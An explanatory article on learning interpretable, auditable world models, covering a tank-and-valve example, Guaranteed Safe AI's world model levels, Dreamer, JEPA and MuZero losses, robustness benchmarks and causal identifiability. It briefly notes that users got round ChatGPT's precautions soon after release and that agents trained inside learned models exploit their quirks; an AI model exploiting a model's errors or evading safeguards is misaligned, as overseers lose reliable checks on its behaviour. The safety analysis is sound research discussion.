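# Learning world models from data, and keeping them interpretable and auditable

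## What is a world model, and why should people be able to read it?

A world model is a description of how a situation changes, including how it changes when someone acts. Examples include the equations an engineer writes for a chemical reactor and a neural network that takes a video game frame and a button press and produces the next frame. People used to write such models by hand, but machine learning produces them from data, usually records of what happened and what somebody did just before. A person or a program can use a model to try out an action before taking it. But a learned model may be wrong in situations nobody has checked, and most learned models are arrays of numbers too large for anyone to read.

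Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) points out that it covers both a video generator that produces beautiful but impossible flames and a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a computer-vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while someone in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act by trial and error, asks whether it improves decisions. The reinforcement-learning sense is narrower and matters most for safety, because it requires the model to predict the consequences of actions.

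### A tank with a valve

A tank holds 100 litres. A pipe at the bottom drains 10 litres a minute, and a valve at the top, when open, lets in 20. Each minute a controller sends the valve a command, "open" or "close". Nine times in ten the valve ends up in the commanded position; one time in ten it stays as it was. The controller cannot measure the water or the valve position directly. It has a gauge that shows the correct water level 80% of the time, 10 litres too low 10% of the time and 10 litres too high the remaining 10%.

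The *state* is the information that the model uses to predict what comes next, here the water level and the valve's position. The *action* is the command, and the *observation* is the gauge reading. The valve's position is a *latent variable*, a quantity that the model uses but nobody observes directly. The *transition model*, p(next state | state, action), gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. At 80 litres with the valve open, the command "close" leads to 70 litres and a closed valve with probability 0.9, and to 90 litres and an open valve with probability 0.1. The *observation model*, p(observation | state), gives the probability of each reading in a given state. At 80 litres, a reading of 80 has probability 0.8, and readings of 70 and 90 have probability 0.1 each. Together, these parts are called a partially observable Markov decision process,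 and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) builds on the same parts.

The model can also answer what-if questions. Suppose the tank stands at 80 litres with the valve open, and the controller sends "close" now and keeps sending it. The tank overflows only if the valve fails three times in a row, taking the level to 90, then 100, then past the top, so the risk is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If the controller waits a minute, two failures are enough and the risk is one in a hundred. After another minute it is one in ten. This tenfold increase with each minute of delay follows from applying the transition model repeatedly, and nobody had to write it in as a rule. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) calls such an imagined run a rollout, and keeps the word trajectory for what happens in the real environment. When there are too many branches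 to work out by hand, a computer samples thousands of rollouts and counts how many end in an overflow.

The observation model also affects the risk. Suppose the controller knows only that the valve is open and the gauge reads 80, and that all levels were equally likely beforehand. Then the true level is 90 with probability 0.1, and the risk of closing the valve immediately rises from 0.0010 to about 0.0018. More than half of that risk comes from the 10% chance that the gauge is reading low.

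A *planner* is a procedure that searches a world model for actions with good predicted results. The model describes only how the tank behaves, not what anyone wants from it, so one planner can use it to avoid floods and another to save water. Oh considers this reuse one of the main advantages of world models over learning each task from scratch.

A program can forecast well without being able to answer what-if questions correctly. For example, if the operator closed the valve only when the tank was nearly full, closed valves will coincide with high water in the logs. A program that has learned only this association would be a poor guide to what closing the valve does.

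### From a tide machine to a trained "dream"

The idea of a world model predates modern computers. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Craik (1943) hypothesized that thought predicts events in three steps: it translates an outside process into symbols, derives further symbols from them, and translates the result back into events. His examples included Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, whose pulleys and levers looked nothing like the sea but combined oscillations in the way that tides do. Shipbuilders designed the Queen Mary using a model in a tank because the model was cheaper to build than a liner. Craik suggested that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions could likewise try out alternatives and react to dangers before they came. He also noted that a working model differs from the thing it imitates, and so is "bound somewhere to break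 down".

Early artificial intelligence researchers built world models by hand. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* gives the example of SHRDLU, a late-1960s program that answered questions about blocks on a table, but whose approach did not scale to realistic settings. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had given up on internal models altogether, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Other researchers set out to build systems that learned their models. In 1990 Jürgen Schmidhuber described a controller with an extra module, already called a world model. According to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), this module was trained to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. *Business World Model* (2026) recounts how Richard Sutton's Dyna learned a model from experience and then practised on hypothetical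 experience drawn from it.

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) made the approach work on raw images. They recorded 10,000 runs of a car-racing game with random driving. One network learned to compress each frame into 32 numbers. Another learned the probabilities of the next 32 numbers, given the current ones, the action and a running summary of the past, which makes it a transition model over compressed frames. A controller with only 867 adjustable weights then learned to drive from the outputs of both networks. It averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, where 900 counts as solving the game; without the predictive network it averaged 632. For a second game, Doom, they trained the controller entirely inside the model's own predictions, which they called a dream, and then moved it to the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that an agent that trains inside a network learns to exploit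 that network's quirks.

### Explicit and implicit models

The tank model is *explicit*, meaning that it is an object separate from the controller. Anyone can open it, find the 0.9 and change it. Ha and Schmidhuber's model is also explicit, since its predictive network can run on its own, but that network consists of several hundred thousand numbers, with no description of cars in words.

A model can also be *implicit* in a network's behaviour. A controller trained by trial and error, with no separate predictor, may still close the valve early enough to compensate for sticking. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses the example of a robot vacuum cleaner: if the computation from camera to motors passes through something equivalent to a position on a floor plan, the network contains a model of the room. The paper's definition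 covers only the state and leaves the effects of actions for later.

How much must such a network know? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent competent at a wide enough range of multi-step goals has a transition model encoded in its choices, and that an outsider can extract it by asking questions. The trick is to offer either-or goals. In the tank, with the valve in plain view, one goal might be "the valve moves in more than eight of ten attempts, or in eight or fewer", and a capable agent heads for the likelier half. Raise the threshold from eight to nine and the choice flips, which places the valve's reliability near 0.9. If the true probability of a transition is P, the error of the extracted value is at most

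√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where n is the longest chain of subgoals the agent can handle, and δ is its shortfall: it reaches each goal with at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. For P = 0.9, n = 101 and no shortfall, the bound is 0.042. Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and it recovered the transitions with low average error even from agents that failed some goals completely.

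This partly answers Brooks, since a general agent cannot do without a model. It is less useful to anyone who wants to inspect that model. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) sets out to lift. The theorem shows that the agent contains the information, but does not claim that the agent plans with it. The extracted model can also miss rare events, which are often the ones that matter for safety. For P = 0.001, the same formula gives a bound of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so the model need not distinguish a one-in-a-thousand accident from one that never happens.

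### Accurate, interpretable, auditable

A model is *accurate* if its predictions come true, *interpretable* if a competent person can understand its parts and assumptions, and *auditable* if someone other than its maker can check it against evidence and stated requirements. People tend to confuse these properties, but a model can easily have one and lack another.

A neural network with five million weights might predict the tank's level to within a litre and still not be interpretable. If its owner keeps the network and the logs private, it isn't auditable either. The rule "the level rises 10 litres a minute whenever the last command was 'open'" is simple enough for a child to interpret, but it is wrong because the valve sticks. If the plant kept no logs, an outsider also has nothing to check the rule against. An inspector can audit the network without knowing how it works. With access to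 the network, the logs and a written tolerance of two litres, the inspector can check whether its predictions were close enough to the logged levels, but can't say much about conditions missing from the logs.

Auditing also needs stated requirements, and the field has few. *世界模型* (December 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), reported that world models still have no accepted standard for evaluation, as language models do. It cited a Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence survey of 102 public benchmarks for world models, robotics and self-driving, which found that the tests were fragmented and that some of their builders were using them to evaluate their own models.

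### Why safety researchers want to read the model

The tank's one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the assumption that each valve failure is independent of the last. Anybody who has worked with old valves will object that a valve that sticks has probably jammed. If it jams permanently one time in ten, the risk of overflow is one in ten, and sending "close" earlier gives more time but doesn't make the tank safer. A log with no failures fits both versions of the model equally well, but an engineer who can read the model will quickly spot the assumption of independence.

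*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this argument, which is most of the case for readable models, to advanced AI. Testing finds failures but cannot show that none are left. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, and users got round its precautions within a day of release. A million safe miles in a self-driving car suggests a low failure rate only while road conditions stay the same, and human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. Without a world model, people can check only a system's outputs, such as a command to a valve, and not the outcomes they care about, such as whether the command causes a flood.

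*What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) emphasizes operating limits. A self-driving car's model may have learned that poor visibility is associated with collisions. But a safety engineer needs to know how safety changes as visibility deteriorates, and at what point conditions no longer match those in which the car passed its tests. Today's models usually don't represent this information. Richens and colleagues add that black-box agents are hard to audit or correct when they know more about the environment than their supervisors do.

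Making a model readable can mean giving up accuracy. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They propose using a less precise model that lists a set of things a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe for every one of them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The proposal comes from seventeen researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, and has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world. The *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The *verifier* produces a checkable, quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

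For the tank, the specification might be that each filling carries at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of overflow. Suppose that the gauge is now perfect and that the controller sends "close" from 70 litres on. The verifier works out that an overflow takes four failures in a row, finds a risk of one in ten thousand, and issues a certificate. The controller can be an unreadable neural network, provided the verifier can establish which commands it sends. Trust moves from the controller to the model and the specification. If the valve can jam, the certificate is still valid relative to the model, and the floor still gets wet. (How much such a proof is worth outside the model is the main dispute about the whole approach.)

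Under this definition, the world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where possible, err towards allowing too many effects. It should represent uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, and record where it applies. The guarantee can be a full proof, a sound upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.

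### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model by how much safety each would give if it worked, not by how likely it is to work. In the table below, a probabilistic causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for how its direct causes and chance determine it.

| Level | World model | What is learned | What is checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the code | The AI system itself | No model to check |
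| 1 | A black-box simulator | The whole simulator | At most its predictions, since nobody can read its rules |
| 2 | A generator of probabilistic causal models | Which causal models deserve how much belief | Whether it gives enough credence to particular models made by people, for instance in the scientific literature |
| 3 | One probabilistic causal model, or a distribution over several | Possibly the models, with machine learning as a drafting aid | The models in full, by human experts in the domain |
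| 4 | Models of real phenomena tied to fundamental physics | Possibly a draft; the proof carries the weight | A formal proof that each model is a sound abstraction of physical law |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the world | A proof that covers all possible worlds |

Learning from data is used mostly at levels 1 to 3. For the tank, level 1 is a network trained on the logs. At level 2, a program assigns probabilities to many theories of the tank, and we check whether the textbook equation for flow through a pipe gets a fair share. This test is useful but weak, because a program can pass it and still spread the remaining probability over bad theories. At level 3, a hydraulic engineer reads every rule and has a decent chance of catching the assumption that failures are independent.

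Level 4 needs a *sound abstraction*, a simpler model that allows for every relevant behaviour of the real system. "The level never rises by more than 12 litres in a minute" is sound if the pipes cannot deliver more, even though the level usually rises much less. Dalrymple and colleagues call this route very ambitious because it needs immense computation. They also concede that physics alone would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the basic laws. Level 5 suits claims about the software alone, such as the claim that the controller never sends "open" and "close" at once, which holds regardless of how the water behaves.

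A world model's level depends as much on how it is checked as on the model itself. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write world models as probabilistic programs, which they place at level 2, 3 or possibly 4 depending on how thoroughly people audit them. They expect predictive accuracy to be the main difficulty with this approach. They also suggest inferring a probability distribution over theories from data, which would reach level 2, or level 4 if the result passed additional checks. Exact inference usually requires more computation than any computer can perform, so this approach relies on approximations. A single system can also mix levels, with strict proofs for its sensors and looser models for the people around it.

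## What do neural world models learn, and where do they go wrong?

Most learned world models are neural networks, which by default are black-box simulators (level 1 in the table above). What the network learns depends on its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the loss, so it doesn't push the network to represent details that don't affect the loss.

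Three kinds of loss are common, and the tank example shows how they differ if a camera replaces the gauge. Each picture shows the water through a glass wall, a small light that is on while the valve is open, and a tree moving in the wind, visible through a window behind the tank.

### Redrawing the picture

The Dreamer systems, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, learn by redrawing what the camera recorded. At each step t, one network updates a running summary of the past, h_t, from the previous summary, state and action. An encoder combines h_t with the new picture x_t to give a latent state z_t. A predictor guesses z_t from h_t alone, without the picture. A decoder then redraws the picture from h_t and z_t, and another output predicts the reward r_t, a number that scores how well the task is going. Leaving out some refinements, the loss is

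L = Σ_t [ −ln p(x_t | h_t, z_t) − ln p(r_t | h_t, z_t) + β · KL( q(z_t | h_t, x_t) ‖ p(z_t | h_t) ) ].

The first term is large when the decoder gave the actual picture a low probability, and the second does the same for the reward. The third, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's guess was from the state the encoder computed with the picture available. β sets the weight of this third term. Once the term is small, the model can run without pictures, feeding each guess into the next step. Dreamer trains its controller on these imagined runs. Each guess is a probability distribution, so in a well-trained model of the tank, the valve would stick in about one run in ten.

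The picture term weights all pixels equally. Suppose the leaves cover 1,000 pixels and the valve light covers 4, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the loss adds up squared errors. Getting every leaf pixel wrong by a barely visible 0.1 adds 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 to the loss. Showing the light as off when it is on adds only 4. Training therefore puts more weight on getting the leaves right, although the light is far more useful to the controller. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in robotics, where a model that predicts pixels may use its capacity on texture and lighting.

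Video generators are often trained with a similar objective but no reward term. Google DeepMind trained the first Genie (2024) on internet videos of platform games, which came with no record of the players' button presses. One network turned each frame into tokens, which are codes for small patches of the picture. A second compared successive frames and gave each change one of eight codes, in place of the missing button press. A third predicted the next frame's tokens, with the loss −Σ ln p(correct token | earlier frames, code). A person could then play by choosing codes. This method makes unlabelled video usable, but a code stands for whatever best explains the change between two frames, which may not be anything the player did.

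### Predicting a summary of the picture

Yann LeCun, who chairs the company AMI Labs, has long argued against predicting every detail. LeCun's alternative is the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA. An encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, z, and a predictor F predicts the next list from earlier lists and actions, a. Nothing has to redraw the picture. Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, a paper from AMI Labs and several universities, use the loss

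L = average over t of ‖F(z_1…z_t, a_1…a_t) − z_{t+1}‖² + λ · SIGReg(Z).

The first term is the squared distance between the predicted list and the actual one. If this were the only term, the encoder could make predictions perfect but useless by turning every picture into the same list. The SIGReg term, weighted by λ, prevents this collapse by pushing the lists, collectively called Z, to spread out like a bell curve with equal width in every direction.

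This loss encourages the encoder to drop whatever the predictor cannot predict. H-JEPA stacks up to four such models, and each level predicts in steps twice as long as the level below. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks to recover facts about the scene from each level's numbers. In a simulated maze with a four-legged robot, every level kept the robot's position, but the higher levels lost the pose of its legs. In another simulation, the higher levels lost information about a moving distractor that sometimes jumped to a random place. They dropped little, however, when the fastest and slowest parts of a scene differed less than twofold in frequency.

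Dropping the leaves helps with the tank, but a sticking valve is also sudden and hard to predict, so the same pressure could remove it too. Squared error causes another problem when an outcome is random, because the single prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average. Suppose the list contains only the water level and the valve position. From 80 litres with the valve open, "close" leads to 70 litres nine times in ten and to 90 litres otherwise. The best prediction is 72 litres with the valve one-tenth open, which never happens. The next two steps give about 62 and 52 litres, so the rollout misses the one-in-a-thousand overflow. A real JEPA learns its own numbers, which might suffer less from averaging, but a model that makes one prediction per step has no built-in way to represent the probability of a rare accident.

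Zhang and colleagues found a stranger failure when they moved on to DROID, a collection of videos in which people steer real robot arms. The room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next, so an encoder can give each recording its own fixed list of numbers. Within a recording, every list is then the same, so prediction is perfect, and the lists for different recordings can spread out as SIGReg requires. The loss is very low even though the model contains nothing about the robot. Planning performance was zero until the researchers added a term that requires the network to work out the action from two successive lists, which is impossible if the encoder has discarded all information about the robot.

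### Predicting only what planning needs

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2020, doesn't have to predict observations in any form. One network turns recent observations into an internal state. A second takes a state and an action and gives a reward r_k and the next internal state. A third takes a state and gives its value v_k, meaning the total reward to expect from there on, and a policy p_k, meaning a probability for each possible action. A planner searches through these states for good moves. Training replays stretches of K steps from the program's own experience, with the loss

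L = Σ_{k=0…K} [ ℓ(actual reward, r_k) + ℓ(estimated return, v_k) + ℓ(planner's choice, p_k) ],

plus a small penalty on large weights. Each ℓ measures a mismatch, and the estimated return comes from the rewards and values later in the game. The internal state has no target of its own. It only has to make these three predictions come out right. MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi without AlphaZero's built-in simulator of the rules, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

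The tank example shows how little such a model may contain. Suppose the only penalty is for an overflow and the valve starts closed. A controller that keeps sending "close" is never penalised. In its experience, the reward and future reward are always zero and the right command is always "close", whether the tank holds 20 litres or 90. A network that treats all water levels as the same gets all three predictions right, and planning with it works perfectly. But nobody can use it to find out how much water is in the tank, so it can't help if the owner later wants to keep 50 litres in reserve for fires.

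Researchers call two models *value-equivalent* if they agree on rewards and values for the policies under consideration. Many false descriptions of the world are value-equivalent to the true one, so success at planning is weak evidence that a model describes the world correctly. In practice, MuZero keeps much more information than this example suggests, because it explores and because the score in a game like chess depends on most of the board. Wang and colleagues see the same trade-off in robotics, where a compact model can support efficient control while hiding the physical structure that people need for inspection or safety-critical use.

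### What the networks can do

The best argument for neural world models is that they can learn from recordings of situations whose rules nobody could write down. Listing by hand how every cloth, liquid and cupboard door in a kitchen behaves would be hopeless, but video of kitchens is plentiful. Zhu Jun, founder of the Chinese company Shengshu, described the available data to 科技日报 as a pyramid. The base consists of hundreds of millions of internet videos, from which a model learns that objects do not vanish and cups do not float upwards. The tip consists of scarce recordings of real robots, which are needed to predict whether a particular grip will slip.

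Networks have learned useful skills from such data. Chu and colleagues report that agents that practise on runs simulated by a world model can match or beat methods without one in Atari games, continuous control and Minecraft. One version of Dreamer handled more than 150 tasks with the same settings. The carmaker XPeng uses its model X-World to test driving software and produce examples of rare situations, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报).

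Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes simulated worlds that respond in real time, with sound, natural human motion and "advanced physics", and that Gemini models can steer. Genie 4 is a research preview for selected testers (Gangwar, 2026, *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*). Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift over time, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). The article gives the hypothetical example of someone who turns a corner in a generated castle and comes back to find an extra tower. Such a change might not bother a film-maker, but buildings in a persistent game world need to stay the same.

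H-JEPA, also from October 2026, is smaller and comes with more informative tests. In the maze, the single-level model LeWM reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while a three-level H-JEPA reached it in 73% and needed less computation for planning. Adding a fourth level lowered success to 63%. Part of the gain came from a better measure of distance. By the lowest level's measure, nearly all faraway places were about equally far from the goal, so the planner had little to guide it. At higher levels, the distance fell smoothly along the corridors toward the goal. Using a higher level's distance, with no other change to the planner, raised success in every version tested.

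The hierarchy doesn't always help. On the Push-T task, the three-level model did badly, probably because the recordings were short. It could train on only 58% as many transitions as LeWM. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) also points out that a planning failure at one level of a hierarchy can corrupt the subgoal it hands down and misdirect every level below. Zhang and colleagues have not yet used H-JEPA to control a physical robot. For the DROID videos, they compared the arm's planned path with the one a human operator had chosen.

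### A new background colour

The camera and background stayed fixed in all of H-JEPA's simulated planning tests. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) introduces an open-source platform for testing what happens when they change. The main task is Push-T, in which a program steers a small disc to push a T-shaped block onto a green outline. Three world models learned from recordings of an expert at this task. LeWM and PLDM are JEPAs that learn their encoders from scratch, while DINO-WM predicts the outputs of a pretrained image network.

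A planner then used each model to get from a starting picture to a goal picture. These pictures came from recordings of either an expert or random movements. The tests with random movements also allowed changing one feature of the scene at a time. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

| Starts and goals | Change to the scene | LeWM | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert recordings | None | 94 | 78 | 92 |
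| Random movements | None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20 |
| Random movements | Shape of the disc | 26 | 52 | 18 |
| Random movements | Colour of the disc | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Random movements | Shape of the block | 12 | 14 | 8 |
| Random movements | Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |

The first two rows have the same task, physics and colours, but the positions in the second are less like those an expert would produce. This change alone lowered LeWM's score by 43 percentage points and DINO-WM's by 72. A new background colour, which has no effect on how a block slides, then lowered both JEPAs from about 51% to 6%.

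DINO-WM's score fell mostly because of unfamiliar positions, and less because of colour. An earlier version of the work, *stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), listed DINO-WM's 10% score with a new background in the same table as its 94% on expert recordings, which makes colour look responsible for the whole fall. The later paper compares the same 10% with 20% for random movements in the usual colours.

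LeWM's success rate held up much better on green backgrounds than on red, blue or purple ones, and the target outline in the normal scene is green. Maes and colleagues suspect that the model relied on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task. Training on many colours might well fix this, since these models had trained on only one colour scheme. An auditor would still need to find out which other irrelevant details affect the models' performance.

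Average prediction error would have been a poor warning of failure. Maes and colleagues ran 256 attempts in each of four conditions, ranging from familiar recordings to scenes with everything changed. Errors grew as the scenes became stranger, but within each condition the errors of successful and failed attempts largely overlapped. A single error threshold is therefore unlikely to work well as an *acceptance test*, the check that a model must pass before use.

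The same study included TD-MPC2, which plans using predicted rewards and values. It managed only 12% on the expert version of Push-T, while a program that merely imitated the expert, with no world model at all, reached 75%. Yet TD-MPC2 did well on other tasks where it could gather its own experience. The likely explanation is that it chose actions unlike any in the fixed recordings, where its predictions were unreliable. (How planners come to exploit a model's errors is a subject for later.)

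### Do video models obey physics?

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model?* (Kang et al., 2024) tested this with simple simulated videos of shapes that moved steadily, flew in arcs or collided. The researchers trained video generators on these, then gave them the first few frames of new videos to continue. For sizes and speeds within the training range, the continuations were almost exactly right. Outside that range, errors were about ten times larger, and neither more data nor bigger models fixed them. Errors on new combinations of familiar objects fell in between. Raising the number of combinations in training from 6 to 60 reduced the share of visibly abnormal videos from 67% to 10%.

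The generators seemed to copy the nearest training example instead of applying a rule, matching colour first, then size, then speed, and finally shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a generator given a blue ball turned it into a blue square. This result is older and comes from small models and toy videos, but it shows that a model can make excellent predictions within its training range without relying on the laws of motion, and that wider training coverage can still fix many of the failures.

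Later work tests general-purpose video generators on more realistic scenes. *WorldModelBench* (2025) gives each video one point for each of five physical laws it respects: objects do not move without a force, deform irregularly, pass through each other or float, and liquids flow naturally. These checks catch glaring mistakes, but a video of a ball falling at half the proper speed could easily get full marks. That error matters for predicting when something will hit the ground.

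*Principia* (2026) tests for such errors by checking relations within a single video. For example, two balls falling side by side should gain speed at the same rate, which can be checked without knowing the scale of the picture. The test gives generators carefully staged first frames and scores each resulting video on its consistency with itself, so memorising real footage does not improve the score. Current generators produced highly realistic textures but failed to preserve the relations that physical laws require. Models that interpret video were no better at detecting the inconsistencies than the generators were at avoiding them, so they are poor candidates for automatic inspectors. The test covers the Newtonian mechanics of visible objects, but not fluids, soft bodies or heat.

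Zidan and colleagues similarly conclude in their survey that video models capture regularities consistent with physics, such as that things generally fall, but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. Building these laws into training or adding a simulation engine reduces violations but does not eliminate them, according to *Robotic Video World Models* (2026). An engine can also calculate what happens while a network draws it, as in the Chinese system Fysiverse since July 2026. People can then inspect the engine's rules, but someone has to supply them.

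Text prompts make the evidence harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that if a user asks for a video of an apple falling from a tree and the apple falls, it is unclear whether the model captured the dynamics or just followed the prompt. A fairer test would show the stalk breaking and leave the outcome out of the prompt. Even then, a model trained only on recordings may have learned an association, as with the valve in the tank's logs, and not what happens if someone cuts the stalk. Zidan and colleagues consider it an open question whether passive video can ever be enough or whether a model must also learn from interventions.

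## When can data reveal causes?

Observational data can sometimes reveal what causes what, but only with added assumptions, which the data usually can't confirm. The right experiments require fewer assumptions.

The standard way to write down causes is a *structural causal model*, which gives each variable X_i a rule of the form X_i := f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i), where U_i stands for chance. The sign := works as in a computer program, so the right side determines the left and not the other way round. In the tank, the rule for the water is

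new level := old level − 10 + 20 × valve,

where "valve" is 1 if the valve was open during that minute and 0 if it was closed. As algebra, the equation also gives the valve's position from the two levels. But bailing out the tank with a bucket does not close the valve. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect turns the model into a *causal graph*.

### Two gauges and three explanations

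Suppose a plant logs the pressure X and temperature Y of a boiler, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.8, and their joint distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve). At least three models could have produced this log. Each N below is an independent chance term, also Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.

- Pressure causes temperature: X := N₁ and Y := 0.8X + 0.6N₂.
- Temperature causes pressure: Y := N₁ and X := 0.8Y + 0.6N₂.
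- A hidden variable H, perhaps the fuel supply, causes both: X := 0.894H + 0.447N₁ and Y := 0.894H + 0.447N₂.

Means, variances and correlations determine a Gaussian distribution, so the three models predict the same distribution of log entries, and even a billion more entries wouldn't help us tell them apart. For example, all three predict that Y averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on days when the log shows X = 2.

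An *intervention*, written do(X = 2), sets X to 2 from outside. In each model, X := 2 replaces the rule for X while the other rules stay the same, and the models now make different predictions.

| Model | Mean Y when the log shows X = 2 | Mean Y under do(X = 2) | Mean X under do(Y = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Y causes X | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| H causes both | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

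If temperature (Y) averages 1.6 after someone sets pressure (X) to 2, the first model is right. If it averages 0, setting Y instead will distinguish the other two models. Readings scatter widely around these means, so a single trial only makes one model more probable relative to another (the next section explains how). An average of 0.7 would rule out all three models and suggest a mixture, in which pressure has some effect on temperature and a hidden cause adds to the correlation.

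A *counterfactual* question is about one particular occasion. Suppose that yesterday X was 1 and Y was 1.1. What would Y have been if X had been 2? In the first model, yesterday's chance term must have been N₂ = (1.1 − 0.8)/0.6 = 0.5. Keeping that value and setting X to 2 gives Y = 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9. In the other two models, Y would still have been 1.1.

Even perfect experiments may not settle counterfactuals. If we change the first model to subtract the chance term, instead of adding it, whenever X is negative, every experiment on X still gives the same spread of results, because a bell curve is symmetric. But if X had been −1 yesterday, Y would have been −0.5 in the original model and −1.1 in the changed one. Nobody can rerun yesterday to find out which is right. Planning ahead needs only interventional answers, and *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) limits its method for learning scientific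 models to these answers. Counterfactuals matter more after an accident, when people want to know whether a different action would have prevented it.

### What observation alone can settle

A feature of a model is *identifiable* if, under stated assumptions, unlimited data of a given kind would determine it. In the boiler example, the direction of causation is identifiable from the two experiments but not from the log.

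A third variable can make observation more informative. If X causes Z and Z causes Y, then X and Y are correlated overall but unrelated among records with the same Z. The same is true if Y causes Z and Z causes X, or if Z causes both. These three causal graphs belong to one *Markov equivalence class*, a group of graphs that imply the same pattern of independence. If X and Y both cause Z, they are instead unrelated overall but correlated among records with the same Z, so observation can distinguish this graph from the other three. For example, rain and the use of a lawn sprinkler may be unrelated, but if the grass is wet and the sprinkler was off, it probably rained.

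Observational data helps least when every variable is directly linked to every other, because any causal order then fits. Ten variables have 3,628,800 possible orders. Experiments can narrow the set of causal graphs that fit the data, as Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2022) point out in *CausalBench*, their work on genes.

Reading causes from patterns of independence usually requires assuming *no hidden common causes*, which means that the data include everything that influences two or more of the variables. In the boiler example, only this assumption rules out the fuel supply. In data for world models, the hidden cause often affects the choice of action. If the tank's operator closed the valve whenever storm clouds appeared, and rain also leaks into the tank, a log that omits the weather will misrepresent the effect of closing the valve. Murphy notes that a model learned from such data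 may predict well under the old operator and fail under a new one. Choosing actions at random or from recorded information alone avoids this problem, but the log must also cover enough different actions.

The method also assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that causal effects do not cancel out exactly. If X raises Y by 0.5 directly and lowers it by 0.5 through Z, the two look unrelated even though X causes Y. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that exact cancellation has probability zero if the strengths of the effects are drawn at random from a continuous range. Random strengths suit the paper's simulated worlds, but engineers build cancellations on purpose. A good thermostat, for example, makes the indoor temperature almost unrelated to the outdoor temperature.

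*Non-Gaussian noise* can reveal direction with only two variables. Suppose the rule is still Y := 0.8X + 0.6N, but X and N are each +1 or −1, like coin tosses. The means, variances and correlation are the same as before. Predicting Y as 0.8X leaves an error of size 0.6, whatever X is. Predicting X as 0.8Y leaves an error of size 0.12 when Y is at either extreme (±1.4) and 0.84 when it is near the middle (±0.2). Only predicting Y from X leaves an error that is independent of the supposed cause, so X causes Y. With Gaussian noise, the errors would look independent in both directions. Shimizu and colleagues proved the general result in 2006, also assuming linear effects and no hidden causes. These assumptions are easy to violate. The noise in Liu and colleagues' simulations isn't Gaussian, but the theorem does not apply because the strength of each effect varies from record to record.

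*Changing environments* also help reveal causes. In the Gaussian boiler example, suppose a second plant has much more variable pressure, with variance 4. If pressure (X) causes temperature (Y), the best prediction of Y is 0.8X at both plants, but the best prediction of X changes from 0.8Y to about 1.1Y. A model in which Y causes X can match this only if both the distribution of Y and the rule for X changed between plants. If we assume that only one mechanism changed, we can conclude that X causes Y, but the data alone can't justify that assumption.

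### When the variables are hidden in pixels

So far we have assumed that someone has chosen the variables. But a camera records pixels, and a world model that learns from them must also infer that the scene contains things like a water level and a valve. *Causal representation learning* tries to recover these latent variables, and sometimes the causal graph connecting them, from raw observations.

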